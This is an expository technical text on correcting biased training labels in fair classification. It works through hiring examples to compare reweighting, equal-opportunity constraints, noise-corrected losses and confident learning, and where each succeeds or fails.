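Suppose 100 people from Group B apply for a job. Forty are strong applicants, each with a 0.9 probability of being qualified, 30 are average with a probability of 0.6, and 30 are weak with a probability of 0.2. In total, 60 are qualified, the same share as in Group A, whose labels are correct. The figures below are illustrative, not published results.

The archive might understate Group B's base rate because qualified people are missing from it. If two thirds of them are missing, it contains:

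| | Positive and negative labels | Observed probability | After weighting positives by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average | 6 and 12 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Weak | 2 and 24 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

One weight restores all three probabilities. Favier and colleagues prove that selection bias multiplies the odds by the same number for everyone in a group, as long as the chance of being missing depends only on group and label, so multiplying by the reciprocal undoes it exactly. They conclude that Kamiran and Calders' method implicitly assumes selection bias of a kind that leaves the overall share of positive labels unchanged. Blum and Stangl's factor has the same form but treats Group A's rate as correct.

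Alternatively, nobody is missing but the managers rejected half of the qualified applicants at random. The archive then has the familiar 30 positives and 70 negatives, and the factor from counts is 3.5:

| | Positive and negative labels | Observed probability | Multiplier needed | After weighting positives by 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18 and 22 | 0.45 | 11 | 0.74 |
| Average | 9 and 21 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
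| Weak | 3 and 27 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 0.28 |

No single constant restores these probabilities. For a person with true probability p and a flip rate of ν, the multiplier needed is

(1 − p(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − p)).

This is Blum and Stangl's formula with the person's own probability in place of the base rate. Their factor is therefore exact only for people whose probability equals the base rate. It makes scores too low for stronger applicants and too high for weaker ones.

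A condition in Elkan's proof helps explain the difference, which is that changing the balance of labels gives correct probabilities only if the mix of people within each label is right. Missing applicants do not disturb that mix, since the remaining positives are typical and no negatives are missing. Wrongful rejections raise the share of strong applicants among the negatives, from 4 of the 40 people who are truly unqualified to 22 of the 70 with negative labels. Applying one weight to all 70 cannot change that proportion.

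The managers might also have shifted the odds for everyone in Group B, as Jiang and Nachum assume. If they divided the odds by 3.5, the observed probabilities would be 0.72, 0.30 and 0.07, and a multiplier of 3.5 would restore all three original values. But the archive would have about 40 positives, and the factor computed from those counts would be only 2.3. With that factor, the average applicants would score 0.49 and the classifier would reject them.

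Multiplying every individual's odds by a constant multiplies the group's overall odds by the same constant only if everyone has the same probability. Selection bias is an exception because it also changes who is in the data. The Jiang–Nachum method avoids the problem by comparing predictions. If the employer lists only Group B, the method raises the multiplier until the group's average predicted probability is 60%, which happens at 3.5.

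The following table compares the constants, assuming that the classifier is flexible and can use group membership:

| What happened in Group B | Correct multiplier | Multiplier from counts | Multiplier from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of qualified applicants are missing | 3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Managers divided everyone's odds by 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Managers rejected half of qualified applicants at random | 2.25 to 11 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

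With missing applicants, the Jiang–Nachum method overcorrects. The people who remain are weaker on average, so a perfect model would predict an average of only 51% for them. The method raises the multiplier until the average prediction reaches 60%, which gives average applicants a score of 0.72 instead of 0.60. Favier and colleagues prove in general that when selection bias has harmed only one group, the correct model does not satisfy demographic parity on the biased data. An employer could avoid the problem by measuring parity on a separate, unlabeled sample with nobody missing.

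When rejections are random, the archive contains the right applicants, so the group's average score should be 60%. A multiplier of 3.5 gives an average of only 56%. The Jiang–Nachum method trains the model repeatedly and raises the multiplier to 4.2, which brings the average to 60%. The scores for the three kinds of applicant are still wrong, at 0.78, 0.64 and 0.32.

### How decisions can still be right

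Blum and Stangl prove that their weighting factor recovers the best classifier when labelers randomly reject qualified people. Favier and colleagues argue that this type of weighting corrects a different bias. The two results are compatible because the first is about decisions and the second is about probabilities.

Blum and Stangl's model has only two true probabilities, η and 1 − η. With an η of 0.1, a flip rate of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.6, their factor turns a true probability of 0.9 into 0.74 and 0.1 into 0.16. Both scores are wrong, but the decisions are right because each score is on the correct side of one half.

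If applicants vary more, some can fall on the wrong side. With a multiplier of 3.5, the classifier accepts members of Group B whose observed probability exceeds 0.22, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.44. It therefore wrongly accepts people between 0.44 and 0.50. For a base rate of p and a flip rate of ν, the effective cutoff with Blum and Stangl's factor is

(1 − p) / (1 + (1 − ν)(1 − 2p)).

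The cutoff moves from one half toward 1 − p as the flip rate rises from 0 to 1. In Blum and Stangl's model, one half and 1 − p both lie between η and 1 − η, and no one falls in that range. The cutoff can therefore move within the range without changing any decision, which is why their proof holds for every flip rate below 1.

The direction of the error depends on the base rate. If only 20% of applicants are qualified and the flip rate is 0.5, the factor is 2.25 and the effective cutoff is 0.62, so the classifier wrongly rejects people between 0.50 and 0.62. Reweighting is still much better than no correction, since an unweighted classifier would reject everyone in Group B.

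A multiplier of (1 + ν)/(1 − ν), which is 3 when ν is 0.5, puts the effective cutoff at one half whatever the base rate. An employer who cares only about decisions at that cutoff could use this multiplier instead, but would need to know the flip rate ν. The Jiang–Nachum multiplier of 4.2 puts the cutoff at 0.38, which is further from one half than the cutoff given by the factor from counts.

### Rankings and risk scores

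An employer with a limited number of interviews may rank applicants instead of using a fixed cutoff. Suppose Group A has the same mix of strong, average and weak applicants as Group B, and the managers randomly rejected half of Group B's qualified applicants. With Blum and Stangl's factor, the classifier accepts 70 people from each group and makes the right decision for all 200 applicants. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, all 40 come from Group A, because its strong applicants score 0.90 and Group B's score 0.74.

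Kamiran and Calders' weights lead to the same 40 interviews. They lower both groups' scores, but the ratio of the groups' multipliers is still 3.5, and that ratio determines how members of one group rank against members of the other. Selection rates at the usual cutoff would be exactly equal, so checking them would not reveal the problem. At the bottom of the ranking the error reverses, and Group B's weak applicants rank above Group A's.

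Incorrect probabilities also matter when people use the score itself, for example to rank hospital patients by risk or set the interest rate on a bank loan. In the hiring example, even an applicant from Group B who is certainly qualified gets a score of only 0.78. If the employer fast-tracked only applicants who scored above 0.80, it would exclude everyone in Group B.

The error is much smaller when a positive label is unlikely for everyone. At a flip rate of 0.5, the correct multiplier is 2.02 for a person with a true probability of 0.02 and 2.11 for a person with a true probability of 0.10, so one constant is nearly right for both. The errors are largest for people who are very likely to deserve a positive label.

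### Two kinds of biased labeler

In Blum and Stangl's model, a manager effectively rejects qualified members of Group B at random, so an outstanding applicant is as likely to be rejected as a borderline one. In Jiang and Nachum's model, the manager demands more evidence from everyone in the group, but applicants with overwhelming evidence usually still succeed.

| True probability | Loss from random rejection | Loss from shifted odds |
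|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 points | 18 points |
| 0.6 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 13 points |

Shifting the odds of a positive label changes its probability most when that probability is near one half. This is closer to the assumption behind Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases.

The data can sometimes show which description fits better. Suppose people with the same features have the same true probability in both groups, and Group A's labels are correct. Favier and colleagues' results then imply that random rejection makes Group B's observed probabilities a fixed fraction of Group A's. If people are missing from the data, or if the managers shifted the odds, Group B's observed odds are instead a fixed fraction of Group A's, so this comparison cannot separate those two causes.

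Favier and colleagues' invented data on degrees are consistent with random rejection at a flip rate of one third, but not with any constant odds multiplier. Raising the rate for women with a master's to the men's rate takes a multiplier of 3. The same multiplier would raise the rate for women with a doctorate only to 86%, and no finite multiplier would raise it to the men's 100%.

Random rejection also limits how confident a model can be, because no observed probability in Group B can exceed 1 − ν. Favier and colleagues suggest that unusually uncertain predictions for one group may indicate label bias. But less informative features could have the same effect, and comparing the groups requires accurate estimates of the observed probabilities.

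The comparison is also weak when positive labels are rare. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, stronger résumés with African-American names had a callback rate of 6.70%. The rates for the other three kinds of résumé imply a rate of 7.86% if employers rejected deserving applicants at random, or 7.91% if they shifted the odds. The actual rate was below both predictions, and the predictions are so close that it would be hard to tell them apart even with a much larger experiment.

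## What reweighting must assume about the true labels

Every reweighting method relies on an assumption about the true labels. Suppose 30 of an employer's 100 Group B applicants have positive labels. Perhaps 30 were qualified and the managers judged everyone correctly, or perhaps 60 were qualified and the managers rejected half of them. The records would be the same either way, so no calculation based on them alone can show which is true.

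Kamiran and Calders' weights and Blum and Stangl's factor Z assume that the groups have equal true base rates. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true probabilities satisfy whichever fairness criterion the employer chooses. If that criterion is demographic parity, the two assumptions are the same, because a group's average true probability is its base rate.

The assumed base rate determines the correction. With weights computed from counts, the archive gives:

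| Assumed true base rate in Group B | Weight on Group B's positives | Cutoff on the observed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 0.22 |

Leaving the data unweighted is also an assumption, namely that the recorded 30% is right.

Even the correct base rate does not show which labels are wrong. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). They supposed that white and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate but that police catch fewer of the white defendants who reoffend, so 12% of the white defendants reoffended without a recorded arrest. The tool's true error rates then depend on whether those defendants had high or low scores, which arrest records cannot show. In most of the possible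 cases, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than the gaps measured using arrests.

### The dispute over equal base rates

The assumption of equal base rates is strongest where independent evidence supports it. Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes that are about equally common across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. Drug offenses are an example. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

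The same authors report limited evidence that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. The assumption of equal base rates could therefore suit one type of offense but not another in the same police records. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings.

Weights that equalize base rates could make the bias worse in health care. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients, and their care cost slightly more. If they also had a larger share of "high cost" labels, these weights would lower their predicted need, when the correct adjustment was to raise it.

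Some researchers defend equal base rates as a description of a fair world. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarizes the "We're All Equal" worldview of Friedler and colleagues, in which all groups are essentially the same in an ideal, unobservable description of people, and bias enters when that description is turned into data. But if unequal schooling left fewer members of Group B qualified for a job, a fair and accurate labeler would still record the difference. Equalizing the base rates would then compensate for unequal schooling, which may be justified, but it would not correct label errors. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends addressing the social causes of such differences.

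### The cost of a wrong assumption

Suppose the managers labeled all 100 Group B applicants correctly and 30 are qualified. The probability of being qualified is 0.75 for each of the 20 strong applicants, 0.3 for each of the 40 average ones, and 0.075 for each of the 40 weak ones. The best classifier accepts only the strong applicants. It makes about 20 mistakes, accepting 5 unqualified people and rejecting 15 qualified ones.

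An employer who wrongly assumes a base rate of 60% gives the positives a weight of 3.5, which lowers the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.22. The classifier then accepts the average applicants too, 28 of whom are unqualified, and its mistakes rise to 36.

The archive would not clearly show that the correction was wrong. The weighted base rate would be 60%, as intended. Accuracy on the recorded labels would fall, but it can also fall when a correction is right.

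### Two biases that cancel out in the totals

Weights computed from counts can fail even when the true base rates are equal. Blum and Stangl give an example, mentioned earlier with smaller numbers, in which group B has 1,200 applicants and the features perfectly separate the qualified from the unqualified. The archive keeps only a third of the unqualified applicants' files, and the managers reject half of the qualified applicants, giving them the wrong label.

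| Group B | True labels | Files that remain | Recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Negative | 900 | 300 | 450 |
| Base rate | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Group A's base rate is also 25%, so Z is 1 and the weights change nothing. But 150 of the 300 qualified applicants have negative labels, so accepting all 300 produces as many disagreements with the recorded labels as rejecting them all. The right rule therefore scores no better in ordinary training than rejecting everyone in Group B.

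The two biases cancel out in the group's totals, where the missing negatives make up for the lost positives, but not among the qualified applicants, because only the managers' errors affect their labels.

The weights can even do harm. If the archive kept only a fifth of the unqualified applicants' files, Group B's recorded base rate would be 31%, higher than Group A's. Z would then be 0.73, and the classifier would reject all the qualified applicants.

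Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested Kamiran and Calders' weights and the Jiang–Nachum method on data with injected bias. They injected label flips and missing data separately, so their results do not cover data with both.

### Training under an equal opportunity constraint

Blum and Stangl propose a different remedy for such data. The employer leaves the examples unweighted but considers only classifiers whose true positive rates, measured on the recorded labels, are equal across groups. From these, the employer chooses the one with the fewest errors on the recorded labels.

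Suppose Group A has 2,400 applicants, 600 of them qualified and all correctly labeled. Three possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Recorded errors in A | Recorded errors in B | True positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the qualified in both groups | 0 | 150 | 100% and 100% |
| Accept the qualified in A and nobody in B | 0 | 150 | 100% and 0% |
| Accept nobody | 600 | 150 | 0% and 0% |

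The constraint eliminates the middle rule, because a classifier that rejects all of Group B must also reject all of Group A. Group A's labels are correct, so rejecting everyone in it adds 600 errors. This breaks the tie in Group B, and training selects the right rule.

The managers' errors do not distort this check, because the managers reject qualified people at random. The 150 recorded positives are therefore a representative sample of the 300 qualified applicants, and a rule's true positive rate is the same on both.

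By Blum and Stangl's Theorem 4.1, training recovers the right rule if that rule makes fewer errors on the recorded labels than either rejecting everyone or accepting everyone in both groups. These comparisons are enough because, in their model, the constrained classifier with the fewest such errors is always one of these three rules. If either of the other two makes fewer errors than the right rule, training picks one of them instead.

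Both conditions are easier to meet when Group B is small and the features are informative. They hold for any irreducible error η below 1/4 if Group B makes up at most a third of the population, and for any η below 1/3 if it makes up at most a quarter. In either case, the constraint works for any flip rate below 1 and any amount of missing data, as long as some examples with each label remain.

When nobody is missing, the conditions reduce to

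r × ν < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)),

where r is Group B's share of the population and ν is the flip rate. The right side is the collapse threshold for ordinary training, so the constraint in effect spreads Group B's label bias over the whole population. With η at 0.1 and equally large groups, constrained training works up to a flip rate of about 0.89, compared with 0.44 for ordinary training.

Z works at every flip rate below 1 in this situation, so the constraint is not always the better remedy. The difference can matter when applicants vary. If both groups have the same mix of applicants, the constraint gives them a common cutoff of 1/(2(1 − rν)). With equally large groups and a flip rate of 0.5, that cutoff is 0.67, so the classifier wrongly rejects people in both groups who have a 0.6 probability of being qualified. In the previous section's example, which used the same figures, Z lowered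 Group B's effective cutoff to 0.44 and every decision was right.

Using the constraint also requires assuming that the best rule finds the same share of qualified people in each group. If the features are less informative for Group B, the best rule might find 90% of the qualified people in Group A and 70% in Group B, and the constraint would rule it out. The assumption can hold even when base rates differ. For example, if the features identify qualified people perfectly, the best rule finds all of them in both groups.

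### Why the other two criteria fail

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. In the example with 1,200 people, the right rule accepts the 150 wrongly rejected applicants among Group B's 450 recorded negatives. Its measured false positive rate is 33% for Group B and 0% for Group A, so an equalized odds constraint excludes it.

When files are missing but every label is correct, equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity. For this result, *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* claims only that the best rule is among the classifiers with the lowest recorded error, which allows for ties.

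Demographic parity fails in the example for a different reason. So many unqualified applicants are missing from Group B that the right rule accepts half of the 600 people who remain, but only a quarter of Group A. A classifier trained under a demographic parity constraint would accept a quarter of each group, so it would reject 150 of Group B's 300 qualified applicants.

Blum and Stangl appear to be mistaken in stating that demographic parity also fails when labels are flipped and nobody is missing. Flipping a label removes nobody from the data, so a rule's selection rates stay the same, and the right rule still satisfies demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande derive exact conditions for recovery under demographic parity, which simplify to the conditions for equal opportunity when label flips are the only bias. Favier and colleagues likewise conclude that minimizing the gap in selection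 rates can recover the fair model under label bias.

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) reach the same conclusion about label flips in a model where each applicant has a single score. They prove that a classifier trained on the flipped labels to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity also satisfies that criterion on the true labels. But the cutoffs rise for both groups, so a classifier can meet the criterion and still reject too many people. They also consider managers who wrongly approve unqualified members of Group A.

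The table shows whether satisfying a criterion on the biased data means satisfying it on the true data:

| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in B rejected at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unqualified people in A approved at random | Yes | No | No |
| People in B missing at rates that depend on the label | No | Yes | Yes |
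| Rejections and missing people in B | No | Yes | No |

Demographic parity is therefore the safer check when the labels are doubtful but the sample is complete. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a lending experiment with only biased labels available, in which only criteria that ignore the label, such as demographic parity, could control the bias.

Equal opportunity depends on the managers' errors being random among qualified people. Suppose a company records whether the people it hired did well and labels everyone it rejected as unqualified. Each group has 60 qualified applicants, and the company hires 48 of them from Group A and 24 from Group B, so the true positive rates of its decisions are 80% and 40%. But every recorded positive is someone it hired, so both measured rates are 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the general formula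 for labels that are correct for accepted people but may be wrong for rejected ones. The measured true positive rate equals the actual rate multiplied by the ratio of actual positives to recorded positives, and this ratio can differ between groups.

### Less regular data and worst-case errors

Sharma and Deshpande extend the equal opportunity result to their model, described earlier, in which the irreducible error varies from person to person. Blum and Stangl's conditions still guarantee recovery if the upper limit on that error replaces η. Sharma and Deshpande also prove that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient if the error is the same for everyone.

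For data of any shape, the constrained classifier can be compared with one that may decline to decide in borderline cases, where a person's true probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, and the conditions hold with δ in place of η, the constrained classifier makes the same decisions about those people. Any damage is therefore limited to borderline cases. With equally large groups and a flip rate of 0.5, these are people with probabilities between about one third and two thirds.

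All these guarantees assume that errors follow a simple random pattern. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) instead studies an adversary who can replace a randomly chosen fraction α of the training examples with anything. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in this earlier work, fairness constraints could greatly reduce accuracy, especially when one group was much smaller than the other.

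Blum and colleagues reduce the damage by letting the classifier ignore the features and decide at random for some people. Under demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is then at most proportional to α, as it is when training without a fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, it can be proportional to the square root of α, which is 10% when α is 1%. Under equalized odds, the loss can be large on some datasets however small α is.

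Small groups are the easiest to attack. According to a bound in the same paper, an adversary who controls 1% of the data can shift a classifier's measured selection rate by up to 17 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the population, but by only 2 points for a group that makes up half.

Of the three criteria, only equal opportunity still worked when random rejections were combined with missing files, but demographic parity holds up better when an adversary chooses the errors. Biased managers probably fall between random and adversarial error, since they do not choose their errors to sabotage a classifier but may not reject people at random either. Blum and colleagues suggest studying such intermediate cases.

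### What the data can rule out

Observed data cannot identify the true labels, but they can contradict some assumptions about them. Favier and colleagues provide a test of whether groups can have equal true base rates if label flips depend only on group and true label. The test assumes that a qualified person is more likely than an unqualified one to receive a positive label, and it gives a range of possible true base rates for each group. If the ranges do not overlap, equal base rates and this pattern of label flips cannot both hold.

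In the invented data on degrees described earlier, 10 of 37 women (27%) have positive labels. The highest rate is among women with doctorates, at 67%. At least 67% of qualified women must have kept their positive labels, because random flips would otherwise have pushed every observed rate below 67%. The women's true base rate can then be at most about 41%, which is their overall rate divided by the highest rate. A similar argument from the highest rate of negative labels gives a minimum of 27%.

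For men, the minimum and maximum are both 71%, because all the men with doctorates have positive labels and all those with bachelor's degrees have negative ones. The ranges do not overlap, so label flips cannot explain these data if the base rates are equal.

The same data do fit the assumption that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified, with the flip rate of one third for women given earlier. Favier and colleagues also call this assumption "We're All Equal", although it compares people with the same features and allows base rates to differ. Under this assumption, the true base rates would be 71% for men and 41% for women. An employer who used Z would multiply the weight of women's positives by 6.75 and raise their base rate to 71%.

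A second invented dataset has 30 men and 30 women at each level of education, and here equal base rates are possible. The men's true base rate could be anywhere from 33% to 83% and the women's from 17% to 67%, so any shared rate from 33% to 67% would fit. The table compares two of the possibilities:

| | Observed rate | True rate if men's labels are correct | True rate if women's labels are correct |
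|---|---|---|---|
| Men, bachelor's | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Men, master's | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| Men, doctorate | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| Women, bachelor's | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| Women, master's | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| Women, doctorate | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| Base rates, men and women | 56% and 44% | 56% and 56% | 44% and 44% |

In one case the labelers rejected 20% of the qualified women, and in the other they approved 20% of the unqualified men. Every label may also be correct, in which case the base rates differ. Here, though, if men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified, label flips that depend only on sex and true label cannot explain the data. Men and women have the same observed rates at the bachelor's and doctoral levels but different rates at the master's level.

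The test cannot rule out equal base rates if people may be missing from the data. Favier and colleagues prove that any dataset is consistent with equal base rates under some pattern of selection bias. Even the first dataset could come from groups with equal base rates if enough qualified women were missing.

The test is also hard to apply because it requires the exact observed probability for every kind of applicant. The limits depend on the most extreme of these probabilities, which are difficult to estimate from small samples. For example, only nine women in the first dataset have doctorates. Even with perfect estimates, several possibilities for the true labels usually remain, and choosing between them requires information from outside the archive, such as a sample of accurately labeled applicants.

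## Corrections that estimate which labels are wrong

An employer who knows the flip rate can change the loss so that, on average, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones. If managers reject qualified people at random, this correction gives the right probabilities for every kind of applicant, which a constant odds multiplier cannot do. Finding the flip rate is harder. Some methods estimate it from the data, and others try to identify individual wrong labels and remove or change them.

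### A loss that cancels the error on average

Suppose the managers reject each qualified member of Group B with probability ν and make no other errors. For a prediction f, the corrected loss for a member of Group B is

- [ℓ(f, 1) − ν × ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − ν) if the observed label is positive
- ℓ(f, 0) if the observed label is negative.

A qualified person keeps a positive label with probability 1 − ν and gets a negative one with probability ν. The average corrected loss for that person is therefore

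[ℓ(f, 1) − ν × ℓ(f, 0)] + ν × ℓ(f, 0) = ℓ(f, 1),

which is the loss on the true label. An unqualified person always has a negative label and contributes ℓ(f, 0), which is also correct.

In the employer's archive, Group B has 30 positive labels and 70 negative ones, and ν is 0.5. Each positive label contributes 2ℓ(f, 1) − ℓ(f, 0). If the prediction is the same for everyone, the group's total loss is

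60ℓ(f, 1) − 30ℓ(f, 0) + 70ℓ(f, 0) = 60ℓ(f, 1) + 40ℓ(f, 0).

This is the loss for 60 qualified and 40 unqualified people. Each recorded positive counts twice, and the negative term cancels the loss from one wrongful rejection.

The cancellation is exact only on average. Suppose ten applicants have identical features and, by chance, seven of them have positive labels. The correction turns the ten labels into 14 positives and −4 negatives. A flexible classifier trained with the logarithmic loss that logistic regression uses can then reduce its loss without limit by predicting a probability ever closer to 1 for these applicants.

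The correction also adds variance. For a qualified person, the variance of the corrected loss is

ν/(1 − ν) × [ℓ(f, 1) − ℓ(f, 0)]².

The factor ν/(1 − ν) rises from 0.25 at a flip rate ν of 0.2 to 9 at a rate of 0.9. If 60 people are qualified, an employer who estimates that number from the recorded positives will typically be off by about 8 when ν is 0.5 and by about 23 when ν is 0.9.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, credit this approach to Natarajan and colleagues' *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). The general version covers flips in both directions. If positives flip with probability d and negatives with probability u, the corrected losses are

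- [(1 − u) × ℓ(f, 1) − d × ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − d − u) for an observed positive
- [(1 − d) × ℓ(f, 0) − u × ℓ(f, 1)] / (1 − d − u) for an observed negative.

### Weights that depend on the features

Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, reach the same goal without negative terms. They weight each example by the true probability of its recorded label, given the features, divided by the observed probability of that label. When the only errors are wrongful rejections, every positive label gets a weight of 1/(1 − ν). If n is the observed probability of a negative label for people with given features, each of their negative labels gets a weight of

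(n − ν) / ((1 − ν) × n).

This equals the probability that the negative label is correct. The table applies the weights to the earlier example of 100 Group B applicants, in which the managers rejected half of the qualified people at random:

| | Positive and negative labels | Weight on each positive | Weight on each negative | Weighted positives and negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18 and 22 | 2 | 0.18 | 36 and 4 |
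| Average | 9 and 21 | 2 | 0.57 | 18 and 12 |
| Weak | 3 and 27 | 2 | 0.89 | 6 and 24 |

The weights restore the true probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Each kind of applicant also keeps its original total weight, so the mix of applicants stays the same, unlike in the Jiang–Nachum method.

Many standard losses are convex, which makes it easier to find the best solution in training. Reweighting keeps them convex because the weights are never negative. Liu and Tao note that the correction proposed by Natarajan and colleagues can make a convex loss non-convex.

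The drawback is that the employer has to estimate the observed probability for each kind of applicant. If the estimate of n for strong applicants is 0.60 instead of 0.55, the weight on their negative labels nearly doubles, from 0.18 to 0.33. Liu and Tao found that estimates from an ordinary probabilistic classifier did not work well, so they used more specialized statistical methods.

### Different flip rates for each group

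Wang and colleagues apply the corrected loss with separate flip rates for each group. They tested it by flipping labels in standard datasets at rates between 10% and 55%, training logistic regression under an equalized odds constraint, and measuring the results on unaltered labels. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, in percentage points:

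| Dataset | No correction | Known flip rates | Estimated flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, two groups | 76.1%, 8.4 | 81.2%, 1.5 | 76.0%, 1.4 |
| Arrests of defendants, four groups | 53.7%, 12.9 | 65.7%, 0.9 | 58.8%, 2.5 |
| German credit, two groups | 70.5%, 2.7 | 68.5%, 11.8 | 71.5%, 11.1 |

With known flip rates, the correction worked well on the arrest and census data. When the rates were estimated instead, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared on the arrest data and all of it on the census data. On the German credit data, which has only 1,000 examples, the correction made the gap between groups much larger. Added variance is a likely reason, because men in that dataset had flip rates of 55% and 35%, which made the divisor 1 − d − u only 0.1.

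Correcting labels that need no correction can also do harm. Wang and colleagues applied the method with estimated flip rates to the original census data, treating the recorded labels as true when they measured the results. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0%, and the gap between groups rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

They also tested a second approach, group-weighted peer loss, which needs only the value of 1 − d − u for each group. It reduces each example's loss by a multiple of the loss from pairing one random applicant's prediction with another's label. This removes the reward for predicting the more common label. Dividing by 1 − d − u then gives more weight to groups with noisier labels. If half of each group is truly positive, the result equals the error rate on true labels minus a constant. Otherwise, the employer has to tune the size of the subtracted term.

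### Fairness constraints on noisy labels

Wang and colleagues also show that enforcing a fairness constraint without accounting for labeling errors can do harm. They consider two identical groups, one with correct labels and one whose labels flip in both directions with equal probability. The recorded positives in the second group include some unqualified people, whom a good classifier tends to reject, so its measured true positive rate is lower in that group. A classifier that treats the two groups alike can equalize the measured rates only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless.

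In a test on census data, 30% of women's labels were flipped, in both directions, and men's labels were left unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates reduced accuracy from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

This does not contradict Blum and Stangl's result for equal opportunity, because the managers in their model never approve unqualified people.

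Wang and colleagues try to repair the constraint with a formula that converts measured error rates into true ones, but the formula appears to be mistaken. Suppose a classifier accepts the 40 strong applicants in the table above. It accepts 36 of the 60 qualified people and 18 of the 30 recorded positives, so the true and measured rates are both 60%, but the formula gives a true rate of 46%. It assumes that the true label and the classifier's decision are independent given the recorded label, but both depend on the applicant's features. Their adjusted fairness constraints rely on this formula, though their corrected loss does not.

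### Estimating the flip rate from the data

If some members of Group B are certainly qualified, any negative labels among them must be wrong, so the share of negative labels among them equals the flip rate. Liu and Tao therefore estimate the flip rate as the lowest predicted probability of a negative label for anyone in the data. In the example, the estimate is 0.55, from the strong applicants. This is slightly above the true rate of 0.5 because only 90% of them are qualified. If every label were correct, the estimate would still be 0.1. With small samples, the estimate can instead be too low, because the lowest of many noisy predictions tends to fall below the true minimum.

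Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues developed, uses more of the data. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes its usual steps as estimation, pruning and retraining. In more detail:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels and predict the probability of each label for every person, preferably with a model that did not train on that person.
2. For each label, average its predicted probability among the people who have it. This average is the label's cutoff.
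3. Count the people whose predicted probability for the opposite label reaches that label's cutoff. These are the suspected errors.
4. Use the counts to estimate the flip rates, remove the most suspicious examples and retrain.

For the 100 applicants in Group B, a model that predicts the observed probabilities perfectly gives cutoffs of 0.37 for positive labels and 0.73 for negative ones. The method flags the 22 strong applicants with negative labels, 18 of whom are qualified. It also flags the three weak applicants with positive labels, whose labels are correct. The estimated flip rates are 55% for positives and 10% for negatives, compared with true rates of 50% and 0%.

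If the employer removes all 25 flagged examples and retrains, the classifier correctly accepts the strong applicants. It still rejects the average ones, because 21 of their 30 labels are negative and the method flags none of them.

The method can count ordinary uncertainty as labeling error. If all the labels in this example were correct, it would still estimate flip rates of 10% for positives and 20% for negatives. This kind of overestimate could be one reason the correction reduced accuracy on the original census data.

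The results can be much worse if both groups share the same cutoffs. Suppose Group A has the same mix of applicants as Group B, and its labels are all correct. The shared cutoffs are then 0.62 for positive labels and 0.69 for negative ones. Nobody in Group B reaches the positive cutoff, so the method misses all 30 wrongful rejections. It also wrongly flags 12 of Group B's 30 positive labels, and removing those examples would make the bias worse.

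In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) address this problem by applying confident learning to each group separately. They report that this method identified biased labels in hate speech data and outperformed competing methods. Wang and colleagues also use separate cutoffs when estimating each group's flip rates.

### Checking a small sample

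An employer can avoid some of these problems by having an independent panel review a random sample of rejected applicants. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 members of Group B, 300 labeled positive and 700 labeled negative, and the panel finds that 43 of the 100 rejected members it reviews were qualified. If the positive labels are correct, about 600 members of the group are qualified and the flip rate is about 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 55%.

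The estimated flip rate will be too low if the reviewers on the panel share the managers' bias, or if the sample leaves out the strongest rejected applicants.

Tjandra and Wiens (2023) use a checked sample to learn the pattern of label errors, not just an average flip rate, and then use that pattern to weight the examples in the full dataset. *GFLC* explains that a clinician creates the sample by reviewing some patients' charts to determine whether their recorded diagnoses are correct. The method does not assume a particular form of error, but the sample must include both correct and incorrect labels.

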